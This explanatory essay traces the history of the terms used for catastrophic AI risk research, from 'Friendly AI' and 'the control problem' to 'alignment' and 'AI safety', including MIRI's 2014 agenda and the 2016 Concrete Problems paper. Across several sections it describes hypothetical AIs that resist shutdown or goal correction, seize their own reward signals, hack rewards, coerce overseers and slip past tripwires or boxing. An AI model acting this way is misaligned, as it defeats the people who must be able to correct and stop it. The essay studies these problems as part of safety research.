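# How research on catastrophic AI risk came to be called "AI alignment" instead of "AI safety"

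## The research and its names before 2014

"AI safety" and "AI alignment" are names for research that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. People now use both for work ranging from testing chatbots to planning for machines more capable than any human. Both names spread largely through a small group of researchers who worried that advanced AI might kill everyone or permanently leave humanity without a say in its own future. Risks this severe are called existential risks. Since 2000 the group has renamed its subject several times, and outsiders have often adopted the new name but given it a different meaning.

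### The worry

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the argument to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, but only if it were "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

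Most later writing is about that proviso. People are bad at stating exactly what they want, and a machine built to pursue a goal pursues the one it was given. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligence, an AI far beyond people at nearly every mental task, whose job is to make as many paperclips as possible. Without any malice, it turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it stops its overseers from interfering because that would mean fewer paperclips. Asking it to make only a million paperclips and then shut down would not obviously help. It could never be quite certain of its count, so it would have a reason to keep counting and to turn the planet into counting equipment.

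Two claims support the argument that AI could be catastrophic. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind. The researcher Steve Omohundro claimed in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself, gather resources and resist changes to the goal. If both are right, the makers of such a machine could not assume that it had the right goal, and they might be unable to correct it afterwards. Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Superintelligence* that once an unfriendly superintelligence exists, "it would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences", so he thought humanity would probably get only one chance.

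The argument has weaknesses. It relies on seeing AI as a machine that maximizes expected utility, meaning that it scores every outcome and picks the action with the best average score. As Burden points out, people do not obviously behave like that, and they are the most generally intelligent creatures known. Bostrom told readers that many of his points were probably wrong, and he did not claim in 2014 that a breakthrough was near.

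### Three kinds of work

Much of the trouble over names comes from the fact that at least three kinds of research have a claim on the word "safety".

Reliability work is meant to make AI systems perform correctly despite errors, attacks or unfamiliar conditions. For example, an engineer might test whether a self-driving car still detects pedestrians in heavy snow.

AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, privacy and other social effects of AI in use. A typical project might test whether a hiring program rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

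Researchers on catastrophic risk study how to prevent the outcomes that Good and Bostrom described. For example, Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley studied how much value a goal-seeking AI should place on someone pressing its off switch. If the value is too low, the AI resists shutdown, and if it is too high, the AI tries to get its overseers to press the switch. The obvious compromise is to make the AI indifferent to whether the switch is pressed, but according to Burden, this gives it a reason to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

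These examples are easy to tell apart, but researchers dispute where the boundaries lie, partly because the methods overlap. In August 2014, MIRI (2014) examined the verification of ordinary autonomous systems as possible groundwork for "AI safety engineering". It drew on a 2010 US Air Force report, which found that engineers could build highly autonomous machines but lacked the methods to certify them. Someone who improves these certification methods is doing reliability work, but may also believe it will one day help to contain a superintelligence.

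Another reason is that for some years researchers divided the work into "short-term" and "long-term" safety. Krueger criticizes this division in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* because it grouped AI ethics with crash-proof cars, though the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other, and because it assumed that existential risk was far off. In *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list of system-safety engineers, Ladkin (2018) quoted a definition that made the same division. The engineers' profession had used the word "safety" long before AI researchers did. The definition listed "undesirable model bias" among short-term safety risks, alongside attackers who tamper with training data. Ladkin warned the engineers that "AI safety" might have nothing to do with safety as they understood it.

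People also disagree about which harms deserve attention. Snoswell (2023) argues in *What is 'AI alignment'?* that bias, misuse and the exploitation of workers are the concrete safety issues, and that catastrophic scenarios are a speculative distraction from them. On that view, AI ethics has the better claim to the word "safety". Most of the researchers in the next few pages would reply that a harm that would kill everyone has to be addressed while it is still speculative.

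The choice of name influences who joins the field. Krueger recalls a researcher telling him "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse. The name also influences funding, because donors budget by field. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, and that its 2017 grants in the area included $30 million to the AI company OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, two very different organizations. Finally, the name helps set the standard of success. If "solving alignment" means getting an AI to do what its developer intends, a developer can succeed without settling whose intentions the AI should serve. Krueger argues in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that the loose uses of "alignment" all make the situation look better than it is. He is a party to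 these disputes, and his evidence is mostly his own experience of the field.

### The people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, produced much of the early theory of how to make a superintelligence safe. He founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in 2013, according to the *Timeline*. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his 2014 book brought the subject to a wide audience. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is co-author of the standard textbook on AI, so academics who ignored MIRI listened to his warnings.

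The other three matter more after 2014. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, gave "alignment" a narrower definition that many researchers adopted. Andrew Critch, a mathematician turned AI researcher in Berkeley, argued for "existential safety" as a separate name. David Krueger wrote the 2020 research agenda *ARCHES* with Critch and later became a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute.

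### "Machine ethics" and "Friendly AI"

The oldest of the names is "machine ethics". Mitchell Waldrop used it in *AI Magazine* in 1987, when he argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers intended it, and called for a theory of those values. An academic field formed under that name around a 2005 symposium. *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) lists variants including "computer ethics", "robot ethics" and "ethicALife".

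People worried about superintelligence also used the vocabulary of ethics. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper in MIRI's collection, treats the choice of goals for a superintelligence as a problem in machine ethics. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* covers the near-term problems of AI, the safety of machines approaching human intelligence, and the moral status of machines. The separation of "safety" from "ethics", which other researchers have since tried to measure, came later.

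MIRI's own term was "Friendly AI". In its tax filings from 2000 to 2006, the institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the term named both a machine that MIRI meant to build and a subject to study. Work on the theory went quickly. In an April 2001 email titled *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that a "small subpaper" he had begun the previous September was now twice as long as the rest of the paper it belonged to.

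The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), followed on June 15. It defined the field as the study of how to produce "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky wrote that "friendly" referred to behavior a human would roughly call friendly, and did not imply any particular internal design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He also did not restrict the term "Friendly AI" to superintelligence. A Friendly AI running a city's traffic would do what was friendly for a traffic controller, and the same AI running a solar system would do what was friendly in that role.

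Yudkowsky ruled out some ways of getting good behavior from an AI. A solution could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, because such a solution might work for a while but would then fail completely. He also thought designers should assume, as a precaution, that they could not restrain the AI by force. That left mostly the AI's goals, which are the subject of most of the text. In his design, the AI would treat its current goals as a fallible guess at what "Friendliness" is, and its programmers' corrections as evidence about the right goals. Such an AI would have no reason to defend its current goals against people trying to improve them.

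So the definition was about behavior, but the research program was about motives. Readers could understandably take "Friendly AI" to mean "AI with good goals", since the subtitle was *The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures*. The glossary added to the ambiguity by giving the term three senses: the field, an AI designed to be Friendly, and an AI that is currently Friendly. Yudkowsky's next large proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", shifted the focus further toward goals. He proposed that a powerful AI's values should be roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, insofar as their wishes agreed.

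### "AI safety engineering"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, rejected machine ethics altogether. He presented *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach* at a conference in Thessaloniki in 2011 and published it two years later (Yampolskiy, 2013). Its abstract calls attempts to let machines make ethical decisions, or to give them rights, misguided. Yampolskiy instead proposed "a new science of safety engineering for intelligent artificial agents" and challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe even while rewriting themselves.

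Safety engineering, as Yampolskiy first described it, required a proof, which is a very demanding standard and a different one from Yudkowsky's. A philosopher could contribute to Friendly AI by working out what counts as benevolent. The distinction did not last long even in Yampolskiy's own work. His later paper with Joshua Fox described the challenge as developing systems with "human-friendly values that they provably retain". The name "safety engineering" stayed, but the proof was now about the systems' values.

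Yampolskiy often gets credit for the shorter phrase as well. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025) dates the coinage to the 2011 paper, and the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* also calls him its originator. Neither source is independent, since the foundation was giving him an award and the university employs him. "AI safety" is also such a plain phrase that other people could easily have come up with it on their own. The 2011 paper is better evidence for a narrower claim, that Yampolskiy proposed safety engineering as a field to replace machine ethics. He was concerned with superintelligence, so "safety" was already being used for catastrophic risk some years before most machine-learning researchers used the word at all.

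### "The control problem"

Bostrom's 2014 book added another name, "the control problem", for the problem of how to control what a superintelligence would do. He divided the possible solutions into two kinds. Capability control limits what the AI can do, for example by sealing it off from the world ("boxing") or shutting it down at signs of danger ("tripwires"). Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants, either by writing out its goals directly or by giving it a procedure for working out better ones. Bostrom called the task of getting the chosen values into the machine "the value-loading problem", which was only one part of the control problem.

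The control problem was broader than Friendly AI in that a sealed box counted as a partial answer, whereas Yudkowsky had told designers in 2001 to assume that no box would hold. The word "control" also suggests restraining something against its will, which fits capability control but fits motivation selection badly, since a machine that already has the right goals hardly needs controlling. Bostrom still used the older vocabulary too, warning of "unfriendly superintelligence" in the preface that introduces the control problem. MIRI wanted a term that a growing academic field could use. It stopped calling its subject "Friendly AI" before the end of the year but did not adopt Bostrom's term.

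## MIRI replaces "Friendly AI" with "alignment", 2014–2015

MIRI was still using "Friendly AI" in drafts of a new research agenda on October 23, 2014. By November 20 its drafts used "aligned AI" instead. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, later checked the dates of the drafts. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished text on December 23 under the title *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Earlier drafts had already described a system "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", and some older MIRI papers mentioned AI aligned with human values. Until that November, though, MIRI used "aligned" only as a description and called the subject "Friendly AI".

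Stuart Russell's earliest known public use of the word comes from the same four weeks. That November the technologist Jaron Lanier argued in *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation on the website Edge, that fear of machines taking over was a kind of religious belief that distracted people from real dangers such as cheap killer drones. Russell (2014) replied in *Of myths and moonshine* that the danger came from objectives that designers specify imperfectly, not from machines waking up or turning evil. If the objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables the machine can change, the machine will often push the other variables to extremes, and one of them may be something people care about. Russell wanted the whole field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He called this "the value alignment problem", and thought it should be as intrinsic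 to AI as containment is to research on nuclear fusion.

According to Bensinger, MIRI and Russell were both looking for a replacement for "Friendly AI" because the subject was becoming a real academic field, and neither liked Bostrom's "control problem". Russell wanted such a field. In February 2014 he had told the charity evaluator GiveWell that the main obstacle to research on AI risk was the lack of a technical framework. He suggested bringing together about a dozen researchers for a week or two to create one, and then approaching government science funders. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) summarizes his views on machine goals under the heading "Defining value" and does not use the word "alignment", so he may not have settled on it yet.

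Outsiders immediately saw advantages in the new vocabulary. One reader of Russell's essay advised MIRI to talk about "value alignment" or "goal alignment". The reader argued that a company with a self-modifying trading program would pay for a proof that the program would keep trying to make money, but would have little use for an institute concerned with the friendliness of AI.

In 2014, MIRI was replacing "Friendly AI" with "alignment", having turned down "the control problem". In his account of MIRI's reasons, Bensinger does not complain that "safety" had grown too broad. People often say that "alignment" replaced "AI safety" because "safety" had come to cover self-driving cars and biased software. That explanation does not fit MIRI's choice, though it may be right about people who took up the word later.

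### Who coined the term

Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested "the alignment problem" to MIRI in conversation, before anyone used it publicly, and that MIRI liked it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, credits Russell with the longer phrase "value alignment problem". The dates are compatible with this, since MIRI's drafts had changed by six days after Russell's essay appeared.

However, someone who hosted Russell at an event and asked him about the name reported that he denied coining it. It is unclear exactly what he was denying, since he could have suggested a phrase to MIRI without regarding it as his own invention.

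Shapiro and Schachter (2002) had used the words "value alignment" twelve years before him, in *User-agent value alignment*, for a similar problem. They started from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which someone has to delegate a task to an agent with different values. In their version, the principal is a user and the agent is a device that can perceive and do only a few things, so the two do not see the task in the same terms. They identified conditions that the user needs to trust the device, and proved that it is always possible to create them. Similar wording appeared at the same series of symposia in 2004.

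Russell could easily have arrived at the phrase without the 2002 paper, which by one later count had only 18 citations. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he named principal-agent games as the closest precedent for his own approach, which might suggest a link to the paper. But the principal-agent problem is standard economics, and Russell illustrated it with an employee who would rather be at home drinking beer and watching football.

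Bensinger's account has problems too. He wrote the fuller version after a brief talk with Yudkowsky, so the two are not independent sources. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the agenda, skimmed that version and said it did not quite match his own recollections, although "maybe it's better than nothing". He did not say which parts he doubted. If Russell disliked "the control problem", it is also odd that he gave his 2019 book the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, though he may have changed his mind.

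Based on this evidence, I think the phrase already existed, Russell probably brought it to MIRI, and MIRI made it the name of a field.

### Why MIRI dropped "value"

MIRI shortened Russell's phrase "value alignment" to "alignment". Bensinger explains that the institute did not want people to think that value learning, the problem of getting a machine to learn what people care about, was the whole problem. He also finds "value alignment" confusing because it can suggest that people and machines both have values that must be brought into agreement. "Values" is a less neutral word than "goals" or "preferences", because in everyday speech it mostly refers to what people have, and Yudkowsky had long used it for what humanity truly prefers.

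The agenda supports the main reason. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. They spent about one page on specifying beneficial goals, which they called value learning. They spent about six on reliable pursuit of goals, because they thought it offered the most problems researchers could already work on.

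To show why reliability is hard, Soares and Fallenstein described an experiment in which a search algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. They argued that a superintelligence could find far stranger shortcuts, so even extensive testing would not justify trusting it. Before anyone built such a system, they wanted a theory of why it should behave well.

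In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a machine only has to make as much diamond as possible, so human values aren't involved. If its designers reward it for observing diamond, it may do best by seizing control of its own observations. They could instead define diamond as a particular structure of atoms and score the machine on how much of it the world contains. But the machine may model the world in terms of quantum physics, and then someone has to work out which parts of that model correspond to atoms, and so to diamond. Soares and Fallenstein called this "ontology identification" and listed it as an open problem. A machine could understand human values perfectly and still face the same difficulty, so a name that mentioned only values would have left out much of what MIRI was working on.

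Value learning was a similarly small part of the papers that MIRI published alongside the agenda. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists six of these papers on technical problems, and only one is about value learning. The agenda later took that longer title. In Soares and Fallenstein's revised version, the section called "The Value Learning Problem" became "Value Specification", which leaves open whether the machine will learn its values.

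### Russell's meaning and MIRI's

For Russell, the problem was mainly what the machine is trying to achieve. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said he was working on how a machine could acquire an approximation of human values. One answer was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a score and looks for behavior that increases it. In the inverse version, the program watches behavior and tries to infer what score that behavior is meant to increase. For example, a household robot that sees its owner get up, grind coffee beans and then look happy should conclude that coffee is part of what people value in the morning.

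The robot should not start wanting coffee for itself, and it should never become certain that it has understood its owner. In his slides on the off-switch problem, Russell explains why the uncertainty matters. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. But if the robot is unsure of the true human objective, it has a reason to leave the switch alone, since the human will use it only if that leads to a better outcome by the human's own standards. Critics could fairly question the assumption that the human knows what is better, and Russell acknowledges elsewhere in his slides that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed.

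Russell also wrote in his lecture slides on value alignment that even "subintelligent" systems need it if they work among people. He gave Quanta the example of a robot that finds no food in the fridge and cooks the family cat for the children's dinner. He thought the market would help pay for the research, because a company that sold one such robot would soon have no customers.

According to Bensinger, MIRI used "alignment" more broadly. Its meaning included limiting what an AI can do and isolating it from the world, because MIRI wanted researchers to use whatever technical means would get good results from powerful AI. He traces the difference to the term "Friendly AI". Russell, who had discussed it in the 2009 edition of his textbook, took it to mean an AI with good goals that defers to people. Yudkowsky had defined it in 2001 as AI that behaves well, however people achieved that. When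 both sides switched to "alignment", each kept its own understanding of "Friendly AI", and they took some time to notice the difference.

This is plausible, since Yudkowsky's 2001 definition was explicitly about behavior but most of the text around it was about designing an AI's goals. However, it does not fit the December 2014 agenda very well. Soares and Fallenstein defined an "aligned" AI as "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". By that definition, an AI with harmful goals in a perfectly secure box is not aligned, even if it never hurts anyone. They also wrote that reliable, error-tolerant designs would be beneficial only if they were aligned with human interests, which implies that a reliable, correctable machine could still be unaligned. So MIRI's first public definition of the word was about goals, much like Russell's. The wider use is easier to see in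 Taylor et al. (2016), which counted designs that limit the damage from a badly chosen objective as a way of "aligning" a system.

Russell had trouble with the word "value" for a different reason. People kept asking whose values he meant to install, and what gave him the right to choose. Russell blamed the word's two meanings, in a passage of his 2019 book that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*. In ordinary speech, values help people resolve moral dilemmas, while in economics and AI, value measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He meant the technical sense, and by then he recommended saying "preferences" instead. A contributor to the political science blog Duck of Minerva had the same complaint, and added that AI researchers, when pressed, usually meant the user's preferences, while Russell had written about humanity's values.

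The longer phrase is still in use, though, and still ambiguous. *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026), a set of lecture slides for a Stanford course, defines the problem as designing AI agents that do "what we really want them to do", and then distinguishes what people intend, what they prefer, what would be in their interest and what is morally right.

### The rocket and the bridge

Yudkowsky argued for the new name on Arbital, a website for explanations of difficult subjects, where he defined AI alignment as research on how to develop advanced AI systems "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He treated "advanced" and "good" as placeholders for ideas still under debate. His definition also covered questions such as how fast an AI might gain abilities once it passed some threshold. He called value alignment, meaning matching an AI's preferences to human ones, the field's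 "primary subproblem". This is the broadest of the early definitions, and Paul Christiano later objected to its breadth.

Yudkowsky's broad definition may go back to 2015, but the earliest good evidence for it is from 2017. He created the page on March 26, 2015, and the surviving text is a revision from January 27, 2017. At least some of that text was written after 2015, because it refers to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016. It also links to an out-of-date "List of Value Alignment Topics", which suggests that Arbital had once used "value alignment" as a label for the whole field. The LessWrong wiki's *AI alignment* page still had the same definition, word for word, in February 2025.

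Yudkowsky's main analogy is a rocket. Building a powerful rocket is a separate achievement from pointing it in the right direction, and "alignment" is meant to suggest the pointing. He disliked "control problem" because it sounded adversarial, as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way and its builders had to fight it.

The rocket image conveys the orthogonality thesis well, since a rocket's power does not determine where it goes. It represents "control" less fairly. Engineers speak of controlling a rocket without implying a fight, and real rockets need control because pointing them correctly at launch is not enough to keep them on course. The image also suits Russell's meaning better than Yudkowsky's own definition. A sealed box might help produce a good outcome from running an AI, but it would not point the AI anywhere.

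Yudkowsky objected that "AI safety" made good behavior sound like an addition to the real work. He argued that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because keeping a bridge up is part of knowing how to build one, and that getting good outcomes should likewise be part of knowing how to build an advanced AI. Russell made nearly the same point in his comparison with fusion.

This is mostly right about design, since nobody designs a bridge first and then calls in a specialist to stop it from collapsing. But engineers also study the safety of bridges as a subject in its own right. After the Interstate 35 bridge in Minneapolis collapsed, Kloeppel, in *A civil engineer reflects on the I-35 bridge collapse and its aftermath*, interviewed Robert Dodds, who studied the safety of bridges, pipelines and aircraft as they develop cracks with age. This work also includes inspection. KHL's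 *Truss issue* describes general inspections, in which a surveyor looks at the bridge from within viewing distance, and detailed ones about every six years, in which the surveyor gets close enough to touch it. The surveyor then rates the bridge's condition from one to five. Kaijian Liu of the Stevens Institute of Technology works on predicting how bridges will deteriorate from inspection reports and weather and traffic data.

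So people other than designers do a lot of work on bridge safety, because even a well-designed bridge can become dangerous. Whether this weakens Yudkowsky's argument depends on the kind of AI. If humanity gets only one chance with a superintelligence, as Bostrom thought, finding a flaw afterward is no help, and nearly everything depends on the design. If developers can release a system, watch how it behaves and repair it, a separate safety discipline is as useful for AI as it is for bridges. Some industries also have separate safety engineers look for hazards in a design before anyone builds it.

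Yudkowsky's argument is also about how researchers should work. He writes that alignment "ought to be" an intrinsic part of building advanced agents. AI developers could ignore it in a way that bridge builders cannot, since a misaligned program may still sell. He objected that the word "safety" separated good behavior from ordinary engineering. This again differs from the common account, since he did not mention self-driving cars or biased software.

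### From humanity's wishes to two strawberries

As MIRI changed its vocabulary, it also lowered its aims for the first superintelligence. In its earlier years, the obvious target had seemed to be coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on humanity's idealized wishes. Much of the work on Friendly AI was about the hard questions this proposal raised, such as how to extrapolate one person's preferences and how to combine those of billions of people fairly.

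Deep learning made that target look unrealistic. In deep learning, programmers train a large neural network on data instead of writing its rules. A celebrated example from early 2015 was DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learned within hours to play Atari games better than people. It received only the screen image and the goal of raising the score. Russell told Quanta that if a newborn baby did that, "you would think it was possessed".

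Bensinger says that such progress led MIRI to think that AI was improving too fast for anyone to settle the details of coherent extrapolated volition in time, and that the successful methods produced systems far harder to analyze, predict and aim than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. MIRI kept coherent extrapolated volition as a long-term goal but decided that the first powerful AI should only carry out a "pivotal act", a limited action that would stop anyone else's AI from destroying the world soon afterward and give people time to work out the rest.

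The strawberry task shows what this would require. The task is to explain how to use an AI to produce two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level, without causing anything strange or disruptive. It involves hardly any moral philosophy, because recognizing two matching strawberries does not require a theory of the good life. But people do not know how to make such strawberries, so the AI would have to invent the technology, and an AI that can do that can probably do many dangerous things. The AI would also have to stop when it was done, unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, which never finishes checking its count.

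The diamond example from the 2014 agenda already avoided philosophical questions, but it set no limit on how much of the world the AI could use. The strawberry task also requires the AI to leave everything else alone. According to Bensinger, MIRI therefore began to use "aligned" to mean something closer to "aimable". This included accepting correction, limiting side effects, and letting people monitor the AI and restrict its abilities.

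Bensinger saw some merit in a definition of alignment that makes it obvious that an aimable AI would be equally useful to someone with terrible aims. But he reported Yudkowsky's worry that if alignment means only getting an AI to do what a particular person wants, idealistic young researchers will conclude that the field exists to make AI useful to powerful people, and that anyone who wants AI to be good for the world should go elsewhere. Bensinger therefore did not want to separate the word from its older, moral sense, and proposed admitting that "alignment" covers several overlapping projects.

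One critic told Bensinger that a pivotal act was another name for a superintelligent weapon, since ending the danger this way would mean imposing one's will on everyone else by force. Bensinger replied that the acts he usually had in mind didn't have to involve attacking anyone. For example, an AI might help run human minds on computers, and those people could then do the slower work of building an AI that acts on humanity's considered wishes. He added that he no longer thought pivotal acts were the best way forward and preferred international agreements to ban dangerous technology.

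Few people outside MIRI followed this at the time. The institute described its basic thinking on Arbital but did not try hard to publicize it, partly because it expected pivotal acts to sound too extreme. Bensinger regrets that many people who supported "alignment research" came to regard it as simply a good thing to do, without knowing what MIRI wanted an aligned AI for.

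## "AI safety" enters mainstream machine learning, 2015–2016

In January 2015, less than a month after MIRI announced its agenda for "aligning superintelligence", dozens of AI researchers signed an open letter that contained neither "alignment" nor "safety". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, had organized the letter around a conference in Puerto Rico, and Galef (2015) announced it on January 11 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". It did not mention extinction or superintelligence, so Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, could sign the same letter as Yudkowsky. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it.

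People discussing the letter did use the phrase "AI safety". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, divides the signatories into "AI scientists" and "AI safety researchers", such as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. A few days later Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, he had signed the letter because "AI safety is important".

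*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the full list of topics behind the letter, divided into a short-term half and a long-term half. The short-term half includes unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons, the legal liability of companies that make self-driving cars, and the possibility that automation will widen inequality along lines of race, class and gender. Its technical part has four headings: verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification. Validity concerns whether the specification is a good one. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up can empty its bin on the floor and pick up the same dirt again. Security deals with attackers, and control with people's ability to correct a system that is already running.

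The long-term half covers systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, under the same four headings. The short-term control section discusses handing an automated car back to its driver, while the long-term one discusses an AI that avoids being switched off because it could not then finish its task. The long-term verification section covers how to prove things about a system that keeps rewriting itself, which is difficult because Gödel's results limit what a formal system can prove about systems like itself. Only this half mentions "aligning" an AI's values with people's, with the word in quotation marks.

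This arrangement let Russell and colleagues present superintelligence as a harder case of problems that engineers already had. They argued that it was worth researching even if it was unlikely, as long as the chance was more than negligible, just as most homeowners insure against fire. They also pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

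The split between short-term and long-term was never very clear. For instance, keeping an AI correctable is on the long-term list, although Russell and colleagues thought people could usefully work on it immediately. Prunkl (2020) later argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that researchers used the distinction inconsistently and that it did not capture their real disagreements. Many researchers wanted to focus only on short-term issues. Conn (2016), who had watched all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI, recalled in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* how often researchers insisted that the talks should stick to those issues.

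### Accidents and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), published on June 22, offered these skeptics a version of "AI safety" they could accept. Three researchers at Google Brain wrote it with one each from OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. A Future of Life Institute grant supported the work on the paper by Paul Christiano, the Berkeley researcher. The paper defined its subject as accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design, and noted that public discussions often already called the prevention of such accidents "AI safety".

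By this definition, a hiring program that rejects women could count as an accident if no one intended it to. Amodei and colleagues nevertheless treated fairness as a separate subject, along with privacy, security, misuse and economic policy. They supported work on all of these and, near the end of the paper, listed them as "related problems in safety". A reader could conclude either that AI safety included fairness or that fairness was a neighboring field.

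Their running example was a robot that cleans an office, and they used it to illustrate five problems.

The first is negative side effects. A robot that earns reward only for carrying a box across a room will knock over a vase that stands in its way. Its designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but there are too many other things to break, and a general penalty on change is hard to define. Suppose the penalty is the distance *d*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *s*<sub>0</sub>) between the room's present state, *s<sub>i</sub>*, and its original state, *s*<sub>0</sub>. The robot then has a reason to stop people from changing the room. It might be better to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but a robot already holding a heavy box may drop it if it suddenly does nothing.

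In reward hacking, the robot finds a way to score well without doing what its designer meant. It can close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more mess if it is rewarded for cleaning up. Amodei and colleagues cited the experiment that Soares and Fallenstein had cited in 2014, in which a search algorithm built a radio instead of an oscillator. They also observed that a system rewarded by a person may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. One defense they suggested was a tripwire, a deliberate weakness that the system shouldn't exploit, so that its overseers could stop it if it did. They conceded that a capable enough system might recognize the tripwire and do its damage elsewhere.

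Scalable oversight is about objectives that people can judge, but only with too much time or effort to do so often. The robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep a stray cellphone, but it cannot ask about every object. The designer may really want the user to be happy with the office after inspecting it for hours, but training has to rely on something easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggested showing a program its reward in only a tenth of its attempts at a simple task, such as balancing a pole, to see whether it could still learn almost as quickly.

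The other two problems can arise even when the objective is right. A robot has to try things to learn, but it should explore safely. It can experiment with ways of mopping, as long as it doesn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but they can hardly list in advance every way of wrecking a power grid.

The last problem is distributional shift, in which the robot faces conditions unlike those it trained in. It might use harsh factory cleaning products in an office, or wash the office pets with soap. Some of the team had seen speech-recognition systems give wrong but highly confident outputs on noisy recordings, so they wanted systems that could at least detect when they were performing badly.

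Amodei and colleagues said little about superintelligence. They cited Bostrom's book for "extreme scenarios" but argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, which could lead to imprecise speculation. They did not reject the scenarios, however. They expected the five problems to become more important as AI became more capable, and they thought their approach would be useful against "both short- and long-term" risks. They considered the risk of large accidents hard to gauge but still worth preparing for.

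### Precision and legitimacy

In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a blog post published with the paper, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". He wanted to ground the discussion in real machine-learning research and start developing practical methods. MIT Technology Review interpreted the paper as Google's attempt to find a middle way, at a time when some AI experts believed talk of superintelligent software was harming their field.

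In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger later described the adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 as an effort to make work on existential risk look legitimate by broadening it to include things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives "Concrete Problems" as an example.

Krueger was in a position to know, since Amodei and colleagues thank him for detailed feedback on the paper. But he presents this as his own view and does not quote anyone who admits to that motive. His example of self-driving cars also doesn't fit the paper well. "Concrete Problems" mentions them mainly as an example of recent progress, while Russell and colleagues discussed them much more, under the name "robust and beneficial".

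The two explanations are compatible, because a problem that a graduate student can study in an Atari game is both more precise and more respectable than superintelligence. Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, had recommended the concept of "scalable AI control" in a December 2015 essay (available as Arbital's *Scalable AI control*), partly because it was "probably more broadly acceptable" than "the superintelligence control problem". He was discussing a different name, so this does not prove Krueger's explanation of "safety", but it does make it more believable.

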